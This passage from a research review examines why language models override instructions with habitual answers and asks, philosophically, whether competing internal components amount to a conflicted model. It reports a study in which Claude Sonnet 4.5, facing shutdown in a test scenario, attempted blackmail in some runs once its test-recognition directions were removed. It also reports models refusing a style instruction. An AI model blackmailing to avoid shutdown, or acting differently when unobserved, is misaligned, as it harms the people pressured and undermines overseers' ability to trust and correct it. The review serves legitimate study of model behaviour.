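The unsuccessful patch lowered the familiar word's logit more than the successful one did, but it failed because it lowered the instructed word's logit even more. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, boosting the copy-suppressing heads stopped the model from outputting "Google", but the model often output a third word instead of "Apple".

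This fits the idea that a separate route carries the instructed word, since damage to one state can cut off that word's support. But a model that had inferred the task would also have to read "big" from somewhere, so task inference predicts the result equally well. A simpler explanation is that the different item usually had a different new meaning, so its state may have carried "cold" instead of "big". Wang suggests repeating the test with a second item that has the same new meaning. The patching experiments also used only antonyms, so they can't explain why interference grows with familiarity in the other kinds of item.

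### Stroop tests for models

In text versions of the Stroop task, language models often answer with the colour word even when told to ignore it. *CogBattery* gave 54 open models a colour word together with a written label for its colour, and told them to name the label and ignore the word. Average accuracy was 92.6% when the two agreed and 55.5% when they conflicted. People who saw real coloured words scored 97.6% and 92.5% respectively. In about 85% of the models' mistakes on conflicting trials (37.6 of 44.5 percentage points), they gave the colour word instead of the label, so most of these mistakes were not random.

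Competing processes would produce this kind of mistake, as they do in the psychologists' Stroop networks. So would task inference, if some models inferred that the task was to read the word. Such a model would pass *CogBattery*'s check for minimum performance, because the check used trials where the word and the label agree. The average of 55.5% could come from a few models that misunderstood the task on every trial, from many that made mistakes on some trials, or from both. The comparison with people is loose because nobody tested people on the text version.

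In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only 4.3 percentage points more than it did in people, and the uncertainty interval for this difference included zero. But across all 54 models, size was not reliably related to interference.

Interference can also come entirely from the prompt, as in the flanker task, where a model must respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the others. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the outer letters called for the same response as the middle one, but only about 40 to 60% when they called for the other response. That is about the level of guessing between two responses, and the researchers suspect that the models may have trouble finding the middle of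 a string. If so, the task was too hard, and the low accuracy can be explained without a habit overriding the instruction. But even when the models answered correctly, they tended to give the right answer a lower probability if the outer letters disagreed with it, which is consistent with both competing processes and a single next-token distribution.

Models that accept images can do the Stroop task on words shown in colour. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the ink colour of words that named a different colour. Its accuracy was 60.0% with a short question and fell to 31.1% with a longer prompt that included "Ignore the written word". With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

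If the model were inferring the task from the prompt, the explicit warning should have helped, so task inference does not easily explain this result. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word drew the model's attention to it, which would strengthen a competing route. But the two prompts also differed in length and format, so the warning may not have been the cause.

They also examined CLIP, a model that scores how well captions match an image. Given captions that named different ink colours, CLIP picked the right one for only about 20% of conflicting images. When they scrambled the letters so that the word no longer named a colour, CLIP was right about 78% of the time. Changing the image's internal vector along word-related directions reliably changed CLIP's choice, but changing it along colour-related directions had far less effect. This resembles the 1990 Stroop network, in which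 the word pathway had the stronger weights. CLIP only matches images with captions, though, so the experiment concerns the relative strength of two signals, not how a model weighs an instruction.

### Puzzles with a familiar solution

People often keep using a method that has worked before, even when a simpler one is available. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a 2008 study in which chess experts kept attending to a familiar solution, although they reported that they were looking for a better one.

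Researchers can see how reasoning models return to a familiar method by reading the steps they write. Jang and colleagues found three patterns in the steps for their altered puzzles and problems. Sometimes the model tried one interpretation of the question after another, sometimes it decided that the question contained a mistake, and sometimes it followed only part of the instructions. One prompt stated that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model dismissed this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

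A model that dismisses a condition as a typo is clearly making an inference about the task. Jang and colleagues added reminders that the problem contained no errors and that the model should follow the instructions. These should have helped a lot if a wrong inference were the whole cause, but Qwen3-32B's score on altered competition problems rose only from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the reminder, with margins of error of 7 or 8 points.

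The researchers also compared each paragraph of reasoning with a solution to the original problem and one to the altered problem. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then it dropped steeply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. On the inference account, each familiar paragraph is further evidence that the problem is the familiar one. On the rival-process account, each one gives the copying heads more familiar text to continue. Cutting the reasoning short raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered problems to 54%, but lowered it on the original ones from 75% to 31%.

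A worked example in *ReverseMath* (2026) is harder to explain by inference alone. The benchmark rewrites mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes still give the old answer. In this example, the old answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote "100-|-1|=20", although the left side equals 99. Doubts about the question could explain why the model rejected −1, but not why it arrived at 20. This suggests that the old answer influenced the output separately from the calculation. It is only one example, and the written steps may not reflect what happened inside the network. Models also gave the old answer less often on newer benchmarks, which they are less likely to have seen in training.

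*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a related error, in which several models gave the classic advice to switch doors in a version of the Monty Hall problem where switching is wrong. Both the competing-processes account and the single-distribution account predict this error.

### When long reasoning helps

If overrides came from a quick habit that a slower process could correct, long reasoning should generally reduce them. It often increased them on Jang and colleagues' puzzles, but it helped on *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a test of 1,012 questions in Chinese and English. Its instructions contradict common practice in training data, such as by asking for code without comments or deliberately wrong answers. The table shows Qwen3-235B's scores on both tests. Jang and colleagues switched the model's reasoning on and off, while *Inverse IFEval* compared its Instruct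 and Thinking versions on the English questions.

| Test | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Altered puzzles | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| *Inverse IFEval*, overall | 40.3 | 54.2 |
| *Inverse IFEval*, deliberately wrong answers | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| *Inverse IFEval*, unconventional formatting | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| *Inverse IFEval*, questions that need correcting | 34.8 | 5.9 |

Task inference explains this pattern fairly well. An instruction to give a wrong answer is hard to mistake for a typo, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to detect and apply it. But an altered puzzle looks like a famous puzzle with a mistake in it, which the model is more likely to "correct" if it reasons for longer. Reasoning also lowered the score on questions that need correcting, which also contain a mistake rather than an unusual request.

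The two-process explanation can account for the difference only with an extra assumption, for example that long reasoning strengthens whichever response the first few steps favour. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different scoring methods and possibly different releases of the model.

### Contradictory system and user instructions

Chatbots usually receive a system prompt from the developer before the user's message, and developers intend it to take priority. When the two contradict each other, neither is a familiar response, but habits can still affect which one the model follows. The order of the instructions also matters. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), when one message contained two contradictory lines, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. At most 2.92% of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged. That count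 relied on keywords, but it suggests that if models detect such conflicts, they rarely mention them.

In *IHEval* (2025), most failures occurred because the model treated the lower-priority instruction as its main task, as task inference would predict. Some answers combined both instructions. When told to extract the verbs from a message and also to translate it into Spanish, Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish. A model that was only uncertain which instruction to follow should produce either the English verbs or a Spanish translation of the message. The combination could have come from two routes that both influenced the output, or from the model inferring a third task, which was to do both.

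Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for at least ten sentences and a user who asks for fewer than five. For each instruction, Zeng added up the attention heads' contributions from its text to the logit of the answer's first word. In 25.6% of the prompts, one instruction raised that logit and the other lowered it. Zeng calls this conflict detection, but the measurement shows only opposed contributions, which both accounts predict. It does not show that a later part of the network responds to the disagreement. Zeng also tried to make the model favour the system prompt by adding a vector to its internal state. The vector shortened answers whether the system prompt or the user had asked for a short one, and in one arrangement a random vector had a similar effect.

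In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose, and used instructions for which a program could check whether a model had complied. All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, Llama followed the system prompt in only 10% of cases, while the model that followed it most often did so in 96%.

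A simple classifier that read Llama's internal state just before the model answered predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy. A classifier that used only the choice of instructions, their phrasing and the role that gave each one reached 80%. The 17-point difference shows that the state contains more than this information, but not that the state decides the outcome.

To test whether it does, the researchers steered the model on four pairs of instructions. They trained a classifier for each pair, averaged the classifiers' four directions, and added the average to the internal state at layer 12. The share of answers that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. A different direction separated the two outcomes on these pairs better than any other they tried, but it raised the share to only 16%. So a direction can predict the model's choice very well but have little influence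 on it.

If the averaged direction controlled a selector between roles, it should work regardless of which role gave which instruction. It did for two of the four pairs of instructions. For JSON and plain text, steering raised system-following answers to 85% in one arrangement but had almost no effect when the two roles swapped instructions. The effect was similarly one-sided for past and present tense. In these two pairs, the direction may favour a particular kind of output rather than a particular role. The evidence for a selector between system and user is therefore weaker than Minder and colleagues' evidence for a selector between context and memory, which worked across many kinds of questions.

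### Larger and newer models

Nearly all the internal evidence in this section comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't read or change the internal states of closed models. In Wang's experiments, interference was lower in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, but the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters.

Model size doesn't always have the same effect. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models were more likely to keep to a stored fact when a prompt contradicted it, but they were also more likely to avoid a programming function they had just used when a prompt said it was deprecated (officially discouraged). Even so, all three models usually kept using the function. They were least likely to give up operators such as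 the plus sign. Task inference predicts this because a Python operator is very unlikely to become deprecated. The rival-process account also predicts it, because using operators is an especially strong habit.

Overrides also occur in much more capable models. GPT-5, with reasoning set to high, scored 74% on the English part of *Inverse IFEval*, and OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, the best result of any model tested. Simple style requests are much easier for models to follow. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, and each adopted the requested style on at least 18 of 20 prompts.

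In the same study, when Jalal-Kamali told the models to keep their values out of their reasoning, Opus 4.7 openly objected or refused on 25 of 100 prompts and GPT-5 on 21. The other four models did so once in 400 prompts combined. A model that lapses into habit usually doesn't mention the instruction, but these replies challenged it. Neither account of overrides was designed to explain this behaviour. It could be a trained response to a particular kind of request, which would require neither a mistaken inference about the task nor a second process that defeats the first.

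## Whether a conflict among components is a conflict of the model

Ablation and patching provide evidence about a language model's attention heads and internal vectors. Even if recall and copying sometimes compete inside the model, it takes a further step to conclude that the model as a whole is conflicted. Philosophers have long debated the same step for people and their brains.

### Two levels of explanation

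In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished a personal level of explanation from a subpersonal one. A personal explanation concerns a whole person, as in "she pulled her hand away because it hurt." A subpersonal explanation concerns her parts, such as the nerves that carried the signal. According to Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, the controversial part was his claim that both kinds of explanation can be psychological. Dennett wanted to defend the way psychologists in the 1960s had begun to break a capacity such as understanding a language into simpler ones, such as telling two inputs apart, and to assign each to a subsystem.

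The distinction also applies to a language model, whether or not the model is anything like a person. We can explain why it answered "Apple" by referring to the whole model ("it wanted to correct the user") or to its parts ("two heads lowered the logit of 'Google'").

Drayson stresses that Dennett was distinguishing two kinds of explanation, not two kinds of thing. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) likewise applies the distinction to representations of the world, not to the world itself. One state could therefore appear in both kinds of explanation. But philosophers have also applied "personal" and "subpersonal" to states, facts, events and levels, which Drayson complained about in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (2012). "Subpersonal state" now has two common meanings. It can mean any state that an explanation in terms of parts refers to,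 even if that state is also a belief, or only states with no everyday counterpart, such as the calculations that detect edges from light intensities.

Drayson illustrates the resulting confusion with José Bermúdez, who used one meaning of "subpersonal" to describe a theory of the mind and, in the next sentence, the other to say that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious reasoning. He concluded that the theory couldn't explain how we evaluate our own thoughts, which doesn't follow. Someone could make the same mistake about language models by arguing that a competition among heads is subpersonal and therefore can't be the model's own conflict. That argument assumes that the competition has no counterpart at the level of the whole model, which is the point in dispute.

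### From competing parts to a conflicted whole

The opposite inference, from competing components to a conflicted model, goes like this:

1. Some components of the model support different answers and compete.
2. These components are parts of the model.
3. If parts of a system compete, the system is in conflict.
4. Therefore the model is in conflict.

The third premise is false, because the parts of a thing can conflict without the thing itself being in conflict. When someone holds a full glass steady, her biceps and triceps pull her forearm in opposite directions, but she isn't torn between bending her arm and straightening it. The phrase "a conflict in the model" makes the mistake easy to miss because it can mean either a conflict among the model's components or a conflict that the model itself has.

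The argument would work if the competing components represented aims of the model. Ablation can't establish this, because it shows only that each route can produce its answer without the other. An agent can also be conflicted without having rival processes. The nurse who wants both to see the school play and to keep her promise to work might weigh the two in a single line of thought.

### Whether psychological words apply to parts

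The neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker hold that psychological words apply only to whole animals. They call applying these words to an animal's parts a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), as Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*. Drayson compares the fallacy to calling hydrogen and oxygen atoms wet because water is wet.

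Bennett and Hacker describe their aim in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) as clarifying the concepts that scientists use, not offering rival theories, so more experiments would not answer their objection. If removing an attention head stopped a model from giving stored facts, they could accept the result and still deny that a head can "recall" anything.

Critics also objected that subpersonal psychology explains an intelligent agent by smaller intelligent agents inside it, each of which would need explaining in turn. Dennett replied that the regress ends if each agent consists of a team of less intelligent ones, because at some level the members are so simple that they can be described without psychological words. He also argued that some parts behave enough like the whole person for the same psychological words to apply to them.

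The reply about ever simpler parts applies well to attention heads. One can say that a copying head "looks for" an earlier word, then explain the looking as a comparison of vectors that yields a set of weights. *The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on the dispute, argues that Bennett and Hacker's charge fails even by their own standards.

Neither Bennett and Hacker's view nor Dennett's implies that a model is conflicted whenever its heads compete. On Bennett and Hacker's view, heads can compete because competing requires no psychology, but a language model can't be conflicted in the psychological sense because it isn't an animal. On Dennett's view, heads can have simple versions of psychological states, but the whole model doesn't automatically share them.

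### What makes a conflict the agent's own

Donald Davidson gave an influential account of how a mind can be divided against itself. In a 1982 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), he gives the example of a man who stumbles on a branch on a park path and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, the man realises that the branch might stick out and hurt someone. He judges that going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but he goes back anyway and returns the branch to the path.

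Davidson rejects two simple explanations. What he calls the Plato Principle holds that nobody intentionally acts against their own best judgement. The Medea Principle, named after the character in Greek tragedy who begs her own hand not to kill her children, holds that a foreign force overpowers the person's will. But then the person doesn't act intentionally, whereas the man in the park chose to go back.

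In Davidson's own account, the man's desire to move the branch is one of the reasons he weighs, and he judges it the weaker one. The desire then also causes him to ignore his principle of acting on his best judgement. It is a reason to move the branch but not to abandon the principle, so it is a mental cause of his ignoring the principle without being a reason for it.

Davidson thought that a mental state causing something without being a reason for it is easiest to understand between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to enter my garden, my wish causes you to come in, but it isn't your reason for coming. He concluded that a single mind must contain partly independent structures that can affect each other in the same way. John Heil objected that this is implausible and that other models can explain irrationality without dividing the mind. Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality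 and Division* defends Davidson.

Competing heads fall well short of the mental structures Davidson requires, each of which is a network of beliefs, desires and expectations that is more consistent than the whole mind. A head that raises the logit of "Apple" when "iPhone" is in the input has no such network. It is closer to what Davidson calls a blind force, which is neither rational nor irrational. Even a mental cause that isn't a reason doesn't always involve irrationality. Davidson's example is remembering a name by humming a tune, and recalling "Apple" from "iPhone" is a similar association. The common picture of an override, in which memory overpowers the instruction, resembles the Medea Principle, on which the agent loses control rather than going against her judgement.

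In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes having a desire from siding with it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to determine what he does. He identifies with his wish to abstain, so if he takes the drug, he has been defeated by a desire he rejects. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who may also want to abstain but doesn't care which desire prevails.

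By this standard, a language model would need a state about which of its own tendencies should prevail. Minder and colleagues found a direction with some of the right structure, because it determines whether the answer comes from the context or from memory. But to count as identification, the value along that direction would have to reflect the model's own preference, and in their experiments it mostly reflected the instruction in the prompt.

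### Three human cases

A participant in a Stroop experiment who is told to name the ink colour and sees GREEN in red ink may feel a pull towards saying "green". She notices the interference, so in one sense the conflict is hers. But she doesn't want to say "green", and on Frankfurt's account she sides entirely with the instruction. The pull comes from a habit of reading, so a person can feel a competition between processes without having conflicting aims or any reason to choose the losing response.

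People often don't notice competition between possible responses. Someone who completes the letters FI as FISH probably has no sense of having rejected FIND and FIRE, although Botvinick and colleagues' network predicts that the alternatives interfere with each other. Even if a region of her brain responds to this interference, it would be odd to say that she was conflicted about which word to choose. Most of the competition documented so far inside language models gives us no more reason than this to say that the model is conflicted.

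Split-brain patients are harder to classify. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter shows a picture only to the half that doesn't control speech, the patient may be unable to name it, but the hand controlled by that half can pick out the matching object. If the two hands reached for different objects, each might be carrying out an aim that fits the information its half has. Philosophers disagree about whether such a patient has one mind, which would make this a conflict within a person, or two, which would make it more like a disagreement between people.

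### What the subject would be in a language model

For a model, it is even less clear what would have the conflict. It could be the weights, a single forward pass, a conversation or the character the model portrays, and the same evidence can mean something different for each.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test scenario in which it played an AI assistant with access to a company's emails. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed internal directions for words like "fake" and "scenario", which appear when the model recognises a test. After that, Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, but in the large majority it still declined and gave ethical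 reasons.

If the subject is the weights, which stay the same in every run, then one subject was disposed both to follow the instruction and to override it. This split in the output is weak evidence of conflicting aims. The weights were trained on text by people with many different aims, so they can produce text that serves opposing aims without having those aims themselves.

The natural place to look for competing heads is a forward pass, which computes a single token. But the main evidence that a model has an aim is that it tries another route when the first one fails, and a forward pass is too short for that. The ambiguity may also disappear partway through the pass. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the internal state reflected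 the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. The experiment concerned the identity of a word, so it doesn't show how a network handles an instruction that opposes a habit.

If each conversation is a separate subject, the 180 runs are 180 subjects, and 13 of them acted differently from the rest. That difference doesn't imply a conflict within any one of them. A single run could still be in conflict if its written reasoning weighed its survival against its ethics and kept returning to both. A commitment made early in the conversation could also affect a later choice. But in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the study, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that a conversation doesn't change the network's long-term connections,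 and they think Claude probably lacks any sense of a continuous self.

A character's conflicts can be independent of the network's. A model might write Hamlet's "To be or not to be" with almost no opposition among its heads, because the next word of a famous speech is easy to predict. There could also be strong opposition among the heads over a comma in the speech of a character who has no doubts. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) similarly argues that brains are parts of human bodies but it isn't clear that they are parts of persons. Heads are parts of the network, but they may not be parts of the character, just as an actor's neurons aren't parts of Hamlet. On this reading, even the second premise of the inference fails.

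Chatbots complicate this comparison because developers train them to play one character, the Assistant, by default. Gurnee and colleagues found that after this training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the model's internal states while it was still reading the user's message. When the model played a different character, its states included the word "fictional". The Assistant seems to have a more permanent place in the network than Hamlet, although Gurnee and colleagues describe the connection to the Assistant's perspective as weak.

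### Whether a language model has desires

All of this assumes that a model, or a character it plays, could have aims. On interpretationist views, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. Dennett defended a version of this but, as Drayson explains, changed his mind about what such attributions refer to. He treated beliefs and desires as useful fictions in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and as complex patterns of behaviour in "Real Patterns" (1991). On these views, an assistant that finds another way to finish a task when it meets an obstacle would be a reasonable candidate for having an aim.

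Davidson was also an interpretationist, but his version makes a conflict harder to attribute than a desire. We can recognise an inconsistency only against a background of beliefs and desires that mostly fit together. If too little fits, we have no grounds for attributing any particular belief. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3-14B's answers about capitals depended almost entirely on the phrasing. By Davidson's standard, it may be wrong to say that the model believes two conflicting answers, because it may have no settled belief about the capital.

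Davidson doubted that conversation alone could show that a computer thinks. He thought an interpreter has to see what in the shared world causes a speaker's words, and the speaker needs a history of dealings with people and things. He also held that knowing a computer's program, like knowing an animal's neurophysiology, isn't enough to attribute aims to it, because a system can represent an end without having it. If he was right, finding a vector for a goal inside a language model wouldn't show that the model has the goal. Models now search, use tools and respond to the results, which a defender of model desires could cite in reply, but these dealings with the world are still much more limited than the ones Davidson had in mind.

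A sceptic can accept that attributing desires to a model predicts what it writes, but explain this by its training text, which is full of people pursuing what they want. Interpretationists can reply that this origin doesn't make the pattern less real, since people also acquire many of their desires from others. The two sides disagree about whether having desires requires anything more than the right pattern of behaviour. If it doesn't, the best evidence of a conflict of aims would be a model that keeps pursuing two incompatible goals across many wordings and obstacles. Opposed logits would be neither necessary nor sufficient for such a conflict.

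### Whether the model can report the conflict

Whether a system can report an internal state might help to identify whether that state belongs to the whole system. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that beliefs are available to consciousness and to reasoning in general, whereas the states involved in processing vision or grammar are isolated in special-purpose systems. Global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, similarly holds that people are conscious of information when it becomes available to many of the brain's processes at once.

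Gurnee and colleagues used their Jacobian lens to look for a comparable distinction in language models. The lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to say it, and they call the states that combine a small number of these directions the J-space. Only 6 to 7% of a concept's internal vector lay in the J-space, but that part accounted for nearly all of the model's ability to report the concept. When they swapped it for the same part of another concept's vector, the new concept was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector.

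States inside and outside the J-space can disagree. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered "French", and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the text, it kept writing in Spanish. This is a little like a split-brain patient whose spoken answer contradicts what one hand has done. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Claude registered the mismatch, so by the test of report it was not a conflict for the model.

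Competition between recall and copying may be hidden in the same way. According to Anthropic, the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. If so, the recall of "Apple" could affect the answer to the iPhone prompt without the model being able to report it.

The J-space matters when a model has to avoid a response. The researchers gave Claude passages that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name either the concept (France) or something else in the same category. Removing the concept's direction in the early layers of the J-space left naming almost unaffected, but Claude failed to avoid the concept about five times as often. Removing it in later layers made the concept less likely under both instructions. Dehaene and Naccache compare the early layers' role to that of the human prefrontal cortex in suppressing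 a habitual response. Avoiding a word on instruction requires knowing which word to avoid but not wishing to say it, so this case is closer to the Stroop participant than to Davidson's man in the park.

Some readings look more like a model in conflict with itself. When the researchers wrote the start of Claude's reply so that it went against Claude's usual preferences, "BUT" appeared in its J-space. "Damn" appeared when Claude was told to suppress a thought and failed. But the lens measures what a model is disposed to say, so "BUT" may mean only that an objection is a likely continuation of the text. For "damn" to be evidence that the model monitors its own conflict, researchers would also have to show that the state behind the word changes how the model handles the interference.

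A model's own statement that it felt torn would be weaker evidence still. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions, Claude used much less experiential language about both itself and other people, such as someone opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The same states therefore seem to support descriptions of the model's feelings and other people's feelings.

A more direct test would use the iPhone prompt to check whether "Apple" and "Google" are both in the J-space in the middle layers, and whether removing the losing answer changes what the model says when asked if it considered an alternative. If only the winner is ever there, the losing answer is like the unnoticed rivals of FISH. If both are there, the model can at least represent the two answers in a form it can report, but the conflict would be its own in Davidson's sense only if it also had a reason to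 prefer each answer.
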